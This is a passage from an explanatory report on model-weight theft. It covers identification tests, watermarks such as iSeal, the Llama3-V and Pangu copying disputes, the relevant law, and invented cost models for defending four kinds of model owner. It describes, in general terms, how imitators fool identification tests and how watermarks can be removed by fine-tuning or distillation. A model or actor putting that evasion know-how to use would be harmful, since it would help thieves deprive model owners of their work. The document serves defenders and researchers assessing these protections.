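Some tests identify a model by its style of answering, which another model can learn. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies providers who advertise a strong model but serve a cheaper one. The researchers fine-tuned small models to imitate larger ones and ran three identification tests. LLMmap sends questions designed to reveal a model's identity, LLM-idiosyncrasies classifies ordinary answers by style, and Model Equality Testing compares two sets of answers statistically. The table shows how often each test misidentified the small model as the larger one, before and after fine-tuning.

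| Small model and its target | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini as Phi-3 Medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

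LLMmap recognised the real Gemma 7B 92% of the time, less often than it accepted the imitation. The rates move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 trials each, so the smaller changes in the last column may be due to chance. The provider in these experiments knew how each test worked and what kinds of questions it used, but not the exact questions.

An owner who relied on such a test could accuse a company that never had the owner's weights. Measuring ability as well as style would help. On a set of school mathematics problems, the imitation of Gemma 7B scored 8.7% and the real model scored 49.6%, a difference that would be easy to detect with 100 questions. For Phi-3, the gap was only 7.5 points, so the owner would need many more questions.

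Two models can also answer alike without any known attempt at imitation. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared models by their one-word answers to 96 questions. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest match, but according to the study, this doesn't prove that either derives from the other. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5. Such a match is a good reason to ask for the weights or training records, but it is not enough evidence to support an accusation.

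### Registration and a judge who holds the questions

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for a thief who controls the copy's answers and may share any question that comes up in court. It relies on a registration authority and a judge whom both sides trust:

1. The authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. It uses the key to generate an encoder, a small program that turns text into coded strings.
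2. The owner receives the encoder and some texts chosen by the authority, then fine-tunes the model to decode them.
3. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the texts, sends it to the suspect service, and measures how closely the answer resembles the original text.
4. The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

If E is the encoder, M′ the suspect model and J the measure of similarity, the judge finds a copy when

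J(M′(E(x)), x) > α

for a text x and a threshold α. An error-correcting code lets the judge recover the text even if the thief has changed some words. An accuser can't easily rig this test, because the authority chooses both the key and the texts.

In its designers' tests on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, iSeal identified every copy through queries, including copies they had fine-tuned or trained to forget a disclosed question. No wrong key worked, even one that differed from the correct key by a single character. The watermark lowered scores on a set of language-understanding tasks from 60% to 59% for Llama 2 13B and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B, and few owners would accept the larger loss.

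iSeal's coded questions also look nothing like a customer's, so a host could try to filter them out. And the encoder in most of the experiments was a simple linear one. Codes of that kind can become predictable once somebody has enough examples, so the judge should disclose as few questions as possible. Since designers' own tests of watermarks have often proved too optimistic, an owner should wait for independent attacks on iSeal before relying on it. Dated commitments and questions held by a neutral party are useful with any watermark, and they cost little.

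### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

At the end of May 2024, three students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. A user then accused them of copying in a Hugging Face thread whose title begins "llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work". Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration as the model they were accused of copying, and the code differed mainly in formatting and variable names. According to the accuser, the team said its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) came from an older MiniCPM model, but the two tokenizer files were different. He also said the team had deleted his complaint from its project page.

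Matching code doesn't prove that somebody copied weights, so the MiniCPM developers also ran Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's code, which worked once they had renamed the parameters. They then tested both models on 1,000 images of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo, which they had labelled themselves and never published.

Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same answer for 87% of the images, while every other pair of models in the comparison had no answers in common. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 made 194, and both were wrong on 182 images. Given the 87% agreement, they must have given the same wrong answer about 118 times. Two good models could agree on correct answers without copying, but so many identical mistakes are much harder to explain.

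The developers hadn't registered this test beforehand, ran it themselves, and gave no false-match rate. The test was still persuasive because the training data was private and the comparison models showed no overlap. The developers also uploaded a copy of the Llama3-V weights so that others could check the result.

Two of the three students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar". They said the third student, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code of China's Model*, Sharma said they had asked Aljadery for the training code and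 proof of originality but got no reply. The team withdrew the model within days, without a court case, but people had already downloaded it several thousand times.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5 14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused it of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer. This gave each model one curve across its layers for each of four types of weight matrix. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored 0.3 to 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

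Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a 2024 Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant licences, so the notice is weak evidence that the weights were copied. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

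The correlation justified an investigation but didn't establish whether the accusation was true. Yoon and colleagues introduced their method in the same paper as the accusation, and they neither fixed a threshold beforehand nor gave a false-match rate. Neighbouring layers often resemble each other, so a strong correlation between two smooth curves can be weaker evidence than the number of layers suggests. Yoon and colleagues also claim that Huawei converted an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, but they give only one documented conversion of this kind for comparison.

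Later evidence is more favourable to the method. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report an accuracy of 99.6% on LeafBench for what appears to be the same technique. That makes the accusation more credible, but a benchmark can't show what happened in this case. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. An examiner whom both Huawei and its critics accepted could have run several methods on the published weights and reported the results together.

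### What a proven claim is worth

Even a conclusive match between Pangu and Qwen might have gained Alibaba very little. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. Proof of copying would mainly have embarrassed Huawei, which said it had trained Pangu from scratch. The owner of a model with a non-commercial licence could demand more, including payment or an end to sales. But a contract normally binds only those who accepted it, so the licence may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party.

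For a closed model, trade-secret law is usually the more promising route. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so access logs and confidentiality agreements also serve as evidence. Prosecutors will pursue trade-secret theft, as the January 2026 conviction of a former Google employee shows, although he took confidential documents rather than weights. American and European law both allow independent development and, in general, reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. An owner whose model was distilled therefore has a harder case than one whose file was stolen, and may depend on terms of service that forbid distillation. If leaked weights spread widely, they may also lose trade-secret protection.

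It remains unsettled whether developers own copyright in a model's weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture, an American appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author. Because a training program sets the weights automatically, an owner would have to argue that people's choices of data and settings were creative enough to count as authorship. Two European courts have since ruled on the copyright of people whose work was used in training, but not on whether developers own copyright in the weights. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of its training pictures. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics.

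This uncertainty also affects takedown requests to hosting sites. Under American law, a site that promptly removes material after a copyright notice is generally protected from liability. The uploader can object, and the site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. An owner without a clear copyright claim can still ask the site to enforce its own rules. Removal stops new downloads from that page but doesn't delete copies people already have, such as those from the thousands of Llama3-V downloads.

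### Which attackers a claim deters

In the earlier cost comparison, q was the chance that the owner catches the thief and makes the claim stick. It can be split into three parts:

q = chance of finding the copy × chance of a match × chance that others accept the match

Suppose a company sells a service based on a stolen model. The owner has a 50% chance of finding it, a 90% chance of getting a match and a 60% chance of winning the argument (all invented figures), so q is 27%. With $2m at stake and $70,000 in other costs, theft costs the company $610,000 on average, slightly more than the $600,000 licence. If the owner has no dated commitment or control models, and the chance of winning falls to 30%, the average cost of theft falls to $340,000, which is less than the licence.

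A thief who runs the model privately might have a 1% chance of being discovered. That makes q about 0.5% and the expected loss $10,800, even if the thief has $2m to lose. An anonymous user probably has less to lose, and the owner may not know whom to sue. Better evidence can therefore deter a named company with customers, investors and assets within a court's reach, but it makes almost no difference to an anonymous user with a private copy.

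## Choosing defences for four kinds of model owner

An owner who knows its most likely thief can work out which defence would deter that thief. Copying pays as long as A + M + qL (the cost of getting the weights, the cost of disguising them and the expected cost of a successful claim) is less than the cost of the thief's cheapest alternative. The table compares these costs for four owners who haven't bought any defence yet. The figures are invented, and an owner should replace them with its own.

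| | Open-weight developer | Hosted start-up | App maker | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest attacker | Company that ignores the licence | Rival with a stolen access token | Two-person firm | State intelligence agency |
| Route | Public download | Account at the host | Phone app | Intrusion or an insider |
| A | $0 | $5,000 | €200 | $10m |
| M | $10,000 | $5,000 | €300 | $0 |
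| q × L | 5% × $1m = $50,000 | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | 5% × €20,000 = €1,000 | About $0 |
| Total cost of copying | $60,000 | $20,000 | €1,500 | $10m |
| Cheapest alternative | Licence, $200,000 | Subscription, $150,000 | Licence, €4,500 | Free model, $200m in lost advantage |

Copying pays in all four cases. A thief can also react to a new defence by spending more on disguise, so the owner should compare the alternative with

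the lowest value of A + m + q(m) · L, over every amount m that the thief could spend on disguise

where q(m) is the chance of a successful claim after the thief has spent m. It makes sense to start with whatever adds most to this total per dollar, and to stop once copying costs more than the alternative.

### A developer that releases weights under a licence

This developer lets anyone download its chat model for research and charges companies $200,000 for commercial use. The most likely thief is a company that downloads the model and sells a service based on it without paying. Access control can't raise A once the weights are public, so the developer has to rely on the disguise, the claim and the licence fee.

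The 5% in the table assumes a 50% chance that the developer finds the service, a 40% chance that improvised questions produce a match, and a 25% chance that others accept the match. A prepared fingerprint, a dated commitment and tests on unrelated models might raise the chance of a match to 90% and the chance of acceptance to 60%. Then q is 27%, and copying costs $10,000 + $270,000 = $280,000, more than the licence.

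But the thief could spend $40,000 on fine-tuning and on rewording the answers. If that cuts the chance of a match to 30%, q falls to 9%, copying costs $40,000 + $90,000 = $130,000, and the thief is $70,000 better off than with the licence.

A watermark may help here. If it keeps the chance of a match at 70% after the thief spends the same $40,000 on disguise, q is 21% and copying costs $250,000. The watermark no longer deters the thief if they can bring the chance of a match back down to 30% for less than $110,000, because that and the other $90,000 of copying costs then total less than the $200,000 licence. The developer should therefore test the watermark at budgets up to and beyond $110,000.

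The developer could also deter this thief with the fingerprint alone by cutting the licence fee to $120,000. With five paying customers, that would reduce revenue by $400,000, probably much more than it would cost to add a watermark by fine-tuning.

The fingerprint and the commitment come first because they need only a few days of computing and some staff time. The developer also has to decide on the watermark before the release, even though it may be less valuable. If the thief publishes the copy instead of offering it only through a service, the developer can compare the weights directly and may not need the watermark.

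### A start-up whose model runs at a host

The start-up fine-tuned a free model on its own expert-labelled data and pays a hosting provider to run it. Repeating the work would cost a rival $320,000, mostly for the data, and a subscription costs $150,000. A stolen access token costs only about $5,000.

Replacing broad tokens with narrow ones and deleting old models from the host might take $10,000 of staff time and raise A to $40,000. Copying would then cost $55,000, still far below the price of a subscription.

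Confidential computing could raise A much further, because a thief with a token would get only an encrypted file and would also have to break into the start-up's own key system. If that raises A to $140,000, copying costs $155,000, and the subscription becomes the better choice.

Published measurements of the throughput lost to this protection range from about 1% to 40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on one machine with the newer B200 processors, and reports a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Confidential.ai, the company behind the second paper, presumably has an interest in the lower figure.

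A service that loses a share s of its throughput needs 1/(1 − s) times as much hardware to serve the same customers. For a start-up that spends $240,000 a year on computing, this gives:

| Processor and software | Throughput lost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| B200, well configured | 1–3% | $2,400–7,400 |
| H100 | 4–8% | $10,000–20,900 |
| B200, standard settings | 30–40% | $103,000–160,000 |

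If the start-up expects a 10% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $600,000 in sales, removing the whole risk is worth $60,000 a year. Confidential computing is worth buying in the first two rows but not in the third, so the start-up should ask the host for a trial on its own workload before signing.

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, on ordinary processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and the delay per token rose by less than 20%, but the overhead rose to 12–24% when they spread the work over two processors. They also considered homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. It can make a calculation 10,000 times slower, which would raise the start-up's computing bill to $2.4bn.

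An ordinary fingerprint is of little use to this owner because it may identify only the free base model. A watermark added during the start-up's own fine-tuning is more specific to its model. Suppose the watermark would raise q from 2% to 8%, but the thief can bring q back to 2% with another $10,000 of fine-tuning. The watermark then adds $10,000 to the cost of copying. If embedding and testing it costs $15,000, each dollar the start-up spends adds only 67 cents to the thief's cost, compared with $3.50 for tidying the tokens and roughly $5 to $40 for confidential computing in the first two rows.

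The start-up should still deal with the tokens first, because confidential computing offers little protection if a token with broad permissions can also change which software the key system approves. The watermark is the lowest priority, and the start-up could reasonably do without it.

### A maker of an app with the model on the phone

The leaf company's classifier is inside its app, and the two-person firm wants to sell a similar app. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study that found most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected, while others encrypt the file but still expose the weights in memory. *TensorShield* (2025) describes getting weights from a device as easy and cheap. An A of €200 is therefore plausible for an unprotected app.

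Raising A helps only up to a point, because the firm can train a substitute instead. The app works offline, so anyone with a phone can have it label 8,000 photographs for free. If computing and the engineer's time cost €1,500, and the substitute is two points less accurate, with each point worth €800 to the firm, the substitute costs the firm €3,100, leaving out the small risk of a claim. Taking the file costs €1,500. Once A passes €1,800, the firm will train the substitute, and protecting the file further will do nothing more to stop this attacker.

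Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, collected published costs for protecting models on phones. These are some of them:

| Tool | What it does | Published cost | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the model's structure and weights | About 1% slower; about 20% more memory; app 3.2–59.8 MB larger | The disguised structure is less similar to the original |
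| DynaMO | Disguises the weights so that they work only in combination | 28.1% more memory | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% |
| MMGuard | Makes the model work only in its own app | 50–69% longer start-up, 449 milliseconds on average | Automatic protection worked for 37 of 43 apps |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a language model in protected hardware | First token 5.2–28.3% later; following tokens 1.3–4.9% slower | Protects the weights while the model runs |
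| THEMIS | Adds a watermark to a model already in an app | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy if labelled data is missing | Worked for 327 of 403 apps |

Disguising the weights is cheap enough to try. If it raises A to €1,200, the file costs the firm €2,500. MMGuard adds about half a second when the app starts, which a farmer would probably tolerate. But its check runs on the thief's phone, where the thief can study and change it.

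Protected hardware is stronger but hard to deploy. TZ-LLM's low overhead depends on letting the protected area use the phone's AI chip, and Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted system for this. Memory is another obstacle. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) gives 32 MB as the size of the protected area in one common system. The leaf classifier takes 80 MB. Rounding its weights to 8 bits would shrink them to 20 MB, but the program and its intermediate results also need space.

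A newer design from the chip company Arm allows more memory. Abdollahi and colleagues estimate that it adds at most 22% to the work of running a model. They counted instructions in a simulator because no compatible hardware existed yet, so the real slowdown could be quite different.

Protecting only part of the model is faster, but researchers disagree about how safe it is. *TensorShield* argues that shielding a few critical groups of weights gives high security, while Abdollahi and colleagues cite work showing that earlier schemes of this kind still leaked private information. The leaf company doesn't need to settle this, because even if it protected the file perfectly, the two-person firm would just turn to the €3,100 substitute.

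The company does better to keep its best classifier on a server and put a smaller one in the app. If the smaller one is five points less accurate, it is no use to a firm that can tolerate a loss of only three. The firm would have to query the server. With a limit of 50 photographs a day and three accounts, it needs 54 days to label its 8,000 photographs. At one cent per label and €1,000 for each month of delay, the substitute now costs

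€80 + €1,500 + €1,600 + €1,800 = €4,980

which is more than the €4,500 licence. With ten accounts, however, the firm needs only 16 days, and the total drops to about €3,710. The server therefore needs identity checks as well as a limit.

A watermark is a lower priority than the measures above. If the rival firm can remove the watermark for €1,000, it adds only that much to the cost of stealing the file and may add nothing to the cost of a substitute. A test that uses the company's private photographs is a better second purchase, because the company can run it on the rival's app, which is open to anyone, and it can sometimes recognise a substitute too.

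### A frontier laboratory

A state agency that runs a stolen model in its own laboratories has no reason to disguise it. Even with a perfect watermark, a 0.1% chance of discovery and a loss of $100m would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of copying. The agency could instead wait about four months for a free model to catch up, but if each month is worth $50m, waiting would cost $200m. A watermark or fingerprint therefore makes practically no difference to the agency's decision.

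Access control is what matters here. If one attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

A = a / p

| Protection | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $4m | 40% | $10m |
| RAND's level 3 | $6m | 10% | $60m |
| RAND's level 4 | $12m | 5% | $240m |

All these costs and chances are invented. On these numbers, only level 4 makes stealing more expensive than waiting.

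Estimates of a are easy to get wrong. RAND warns against costing an attack at the purchase price of its tools, say $500,000 for a way to run code through the Chrome browser, because a state develops such tools once and uses them many times. If reuse halves the cost of an attempt at level 4, A falls to $120m and theft becomes profitable again. An agency may also go ahead at a loss. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give it a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

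A laboratory that already has level 2 should work towards level 3 next. RAND doesn't count insiders among the threats that level 2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The laboratory should therefore begin by reducing the number of people who can copy the weights and the number of machines that hold them, and by giving researchers software that lets them use the model without access to the weights file.

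Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the first two levels impose little operational burden, that an organisation could probably adopt level 3 and still be recognisable as a company, and that levels 4 and 5 would reshape how it works. They were writing about know-how, which is more spread out than weights, so the burden for weights may be smaller. For weights as well as know-how, their advice is that an organisation that may need the highest levels later should start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and suppliers, which take years. RAND says that companies could build its highly secure data centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for pilot projects. A laboratory could try one with its most sensitive model before moving its other models.

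The same laboratory also faces rivals that copy its model through queries. At list price, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost about $15m. If they saved a rival $50m, a tenth of a $500m training run, its net saving would be $35m. If better detection removed 90% of the useful data, the same amount of useful data would cost $150m, more than the $50m it saved. The laboratory shouldn't wait for level 4 to introduce detection and hidden reasoning, because neither requires rebuilding its data centres.

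### Which defence works against whom

| Attacker | Access control | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that breaks a public licence | No use, because anyone can download the weights | Useful if it survives disguise that defeats the fingerprint | Buy first, because the owner can question a service that is on sale |
| Rival with a stolen token | Buy first, because the token is the cheap way in | Small effect, because the rival can fine-tune it away | Weak, because it may identify only the free base model |
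| Small firm that opens a phone app | Buy first, by keeping the best model on a server | Small effect, because a substitute may not inherit it | Useful, because private photographs can test a public app |
| State agency | The only effective choice, because it raises the cost of getting the weights | No use against private copies, though it can show which partner leaked | No use against private copies, though it can identify one that becomes public |
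| Rival laboratory that copies through queries | Buy first, because detection makes each useful answer dearer | May help a claim, because a student model can inherit a pattern in the answers | Weak, because the student has weights of its own |

### Testing a defence at the right budget

Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their guidelines for researchers who copy image classifiers by querying them. Most of their advice also suits an owner who wants to know whether a watermark survives attempts to remove it. The procedure adapted for that owner has five steps.

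1. **Describe the attacker before the first test.** Write down the data, computing, access, knowledge of the architecture and whether the attacker starts from a free pre-trained model, which 29 of the 47 papers in their review left out. For copying through queries, also fix how detailed the answers are and how many the attacker can get, including those used to check the copy.
2. **Set several budgets, up to the cheapest alternative.** Record how much of each budget the attack needed. An attack with a limit of 40,000 queries may stop improving after 15,000.
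3. **Tell the testers how the defence works, but not the secret.** *MirageNet* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on devices, assumes an attacker who knows the protection scheme and can read everything outside the protected hardware, but can't get the keys inside it.
4. **Run the same attack on an unprotected model.** Keep the test data the same, and switch off parts of the defence one at a time to see which ones help. The testers should not be the people who designed the defence.
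5. **Report the removal cost, the lost quality and the remaining chance of a match together.** Include the attacks that failed, so that nobody pays to repeat them.

In this invented result for the open-weight developer's watermark, each lost point of quality is worth $15,000 to the thief, and q is 0.3 times the chance of a match.

| Spent on removal | Quality lost | Chance of a match | q × $1m | Total cost of copying |
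|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | 90% | $270,000 | $280,000 |
| $40,000 | None | 70% | $210,000 | $250,000 |
| $80,000 | 2 points, $30,000 | 40% | $120,000 | $230,000 |
| $120,000 | 6 points, $90,000 | 10% | $30,000 | $240,000 |
| $200,000 | 6 points, $90,000 | 0% | $0 | $290,000 |

The thief's best choice is to spend $80,000, which brings the cost of copying to $230,000. A licence costs $200,000, so the watermark deters a company that can buy one, but not a company that the developer refuses to sell to. That company's alternative is to use a free model and lose $300,000, which is more than copying costs in any row of the table.

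Tests of copying through queries should express the number of queries relative to the size of the original training set. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while attacks without any real data usually needed at least 100. The two-person firm's 8,000 photographs amount to 0.04 queries per example. Without any photographs, the firm might need 20 million queries, which at one cent each would cost €200,000, as much as labelling the leaf company's whole collection. An owner with a paid service needn't spend much on testing that attack.

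The owner should also test the defence against an attacker who wants to steal only part of what the model can do. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a substitute trained on only some of the classes did better than one trained on all of them with the same number of queries. If the two-person firm cares only about grapevines, a test on all 20 diseases could make the defence look stronger than it is.

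The result is still hard to price. The guidelines list the true cost of building a model, including the search for good settings, as an open question. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the owner should check whether the low and high estimates lead to different decisions.

### Mistakes in threat models and how they show

Some owners use a watermark against a thief who will never let outsiders query the stolen model. These owners usually plan the secret questions in detail but not where anyone would ask them. An owner should estimate the chance of finding the copy before paying for a better test, because q can't be higher than that chance.

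Another mistake is to assume that someone who can't train a model can't break in either. The mistake shows in a threat model that covers the attacker's photographs and processors but leaves out passwords, former employees and the host. The hosted start-up's rival would need $320,000 to repeat the training but $5,000 to get the file. Breaking in doesn't always take expensive equipment. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

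A test may also cover only accidental changes. The report on such a test lists compression, conversion to another file format and ordinary fine-tuning, but gives no attacker's budget or figure for lost quality. Owners do need these tests because, as Huang and colleagues warn, moving a stolen model into a different app can disrupt the answers a watermark test relies on, even when the model works normally for its users. But passing them shows only that the owner can catch a thief who isn't trying to hide the theft.

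Threat models go out of date as free models improve. A threat model needs updating if its value of D is older than the best free model for the attacker's task. Suppose a new free model cuts the open-weight developer's D from $300,000 to $100,000. Copying costs $130,000 with the fingerprint alone, so this thief would now choose the free model. The developer no longer needs the watermark to deter them, but will struggle to sell licences at $200,000. However, the new free model might also be better at rewording a stolen model's answers, which would make disguise cheaper. The developer should recalculate both D and M after each such release, and repeat the removal test with the new model before paying to renew the defence.
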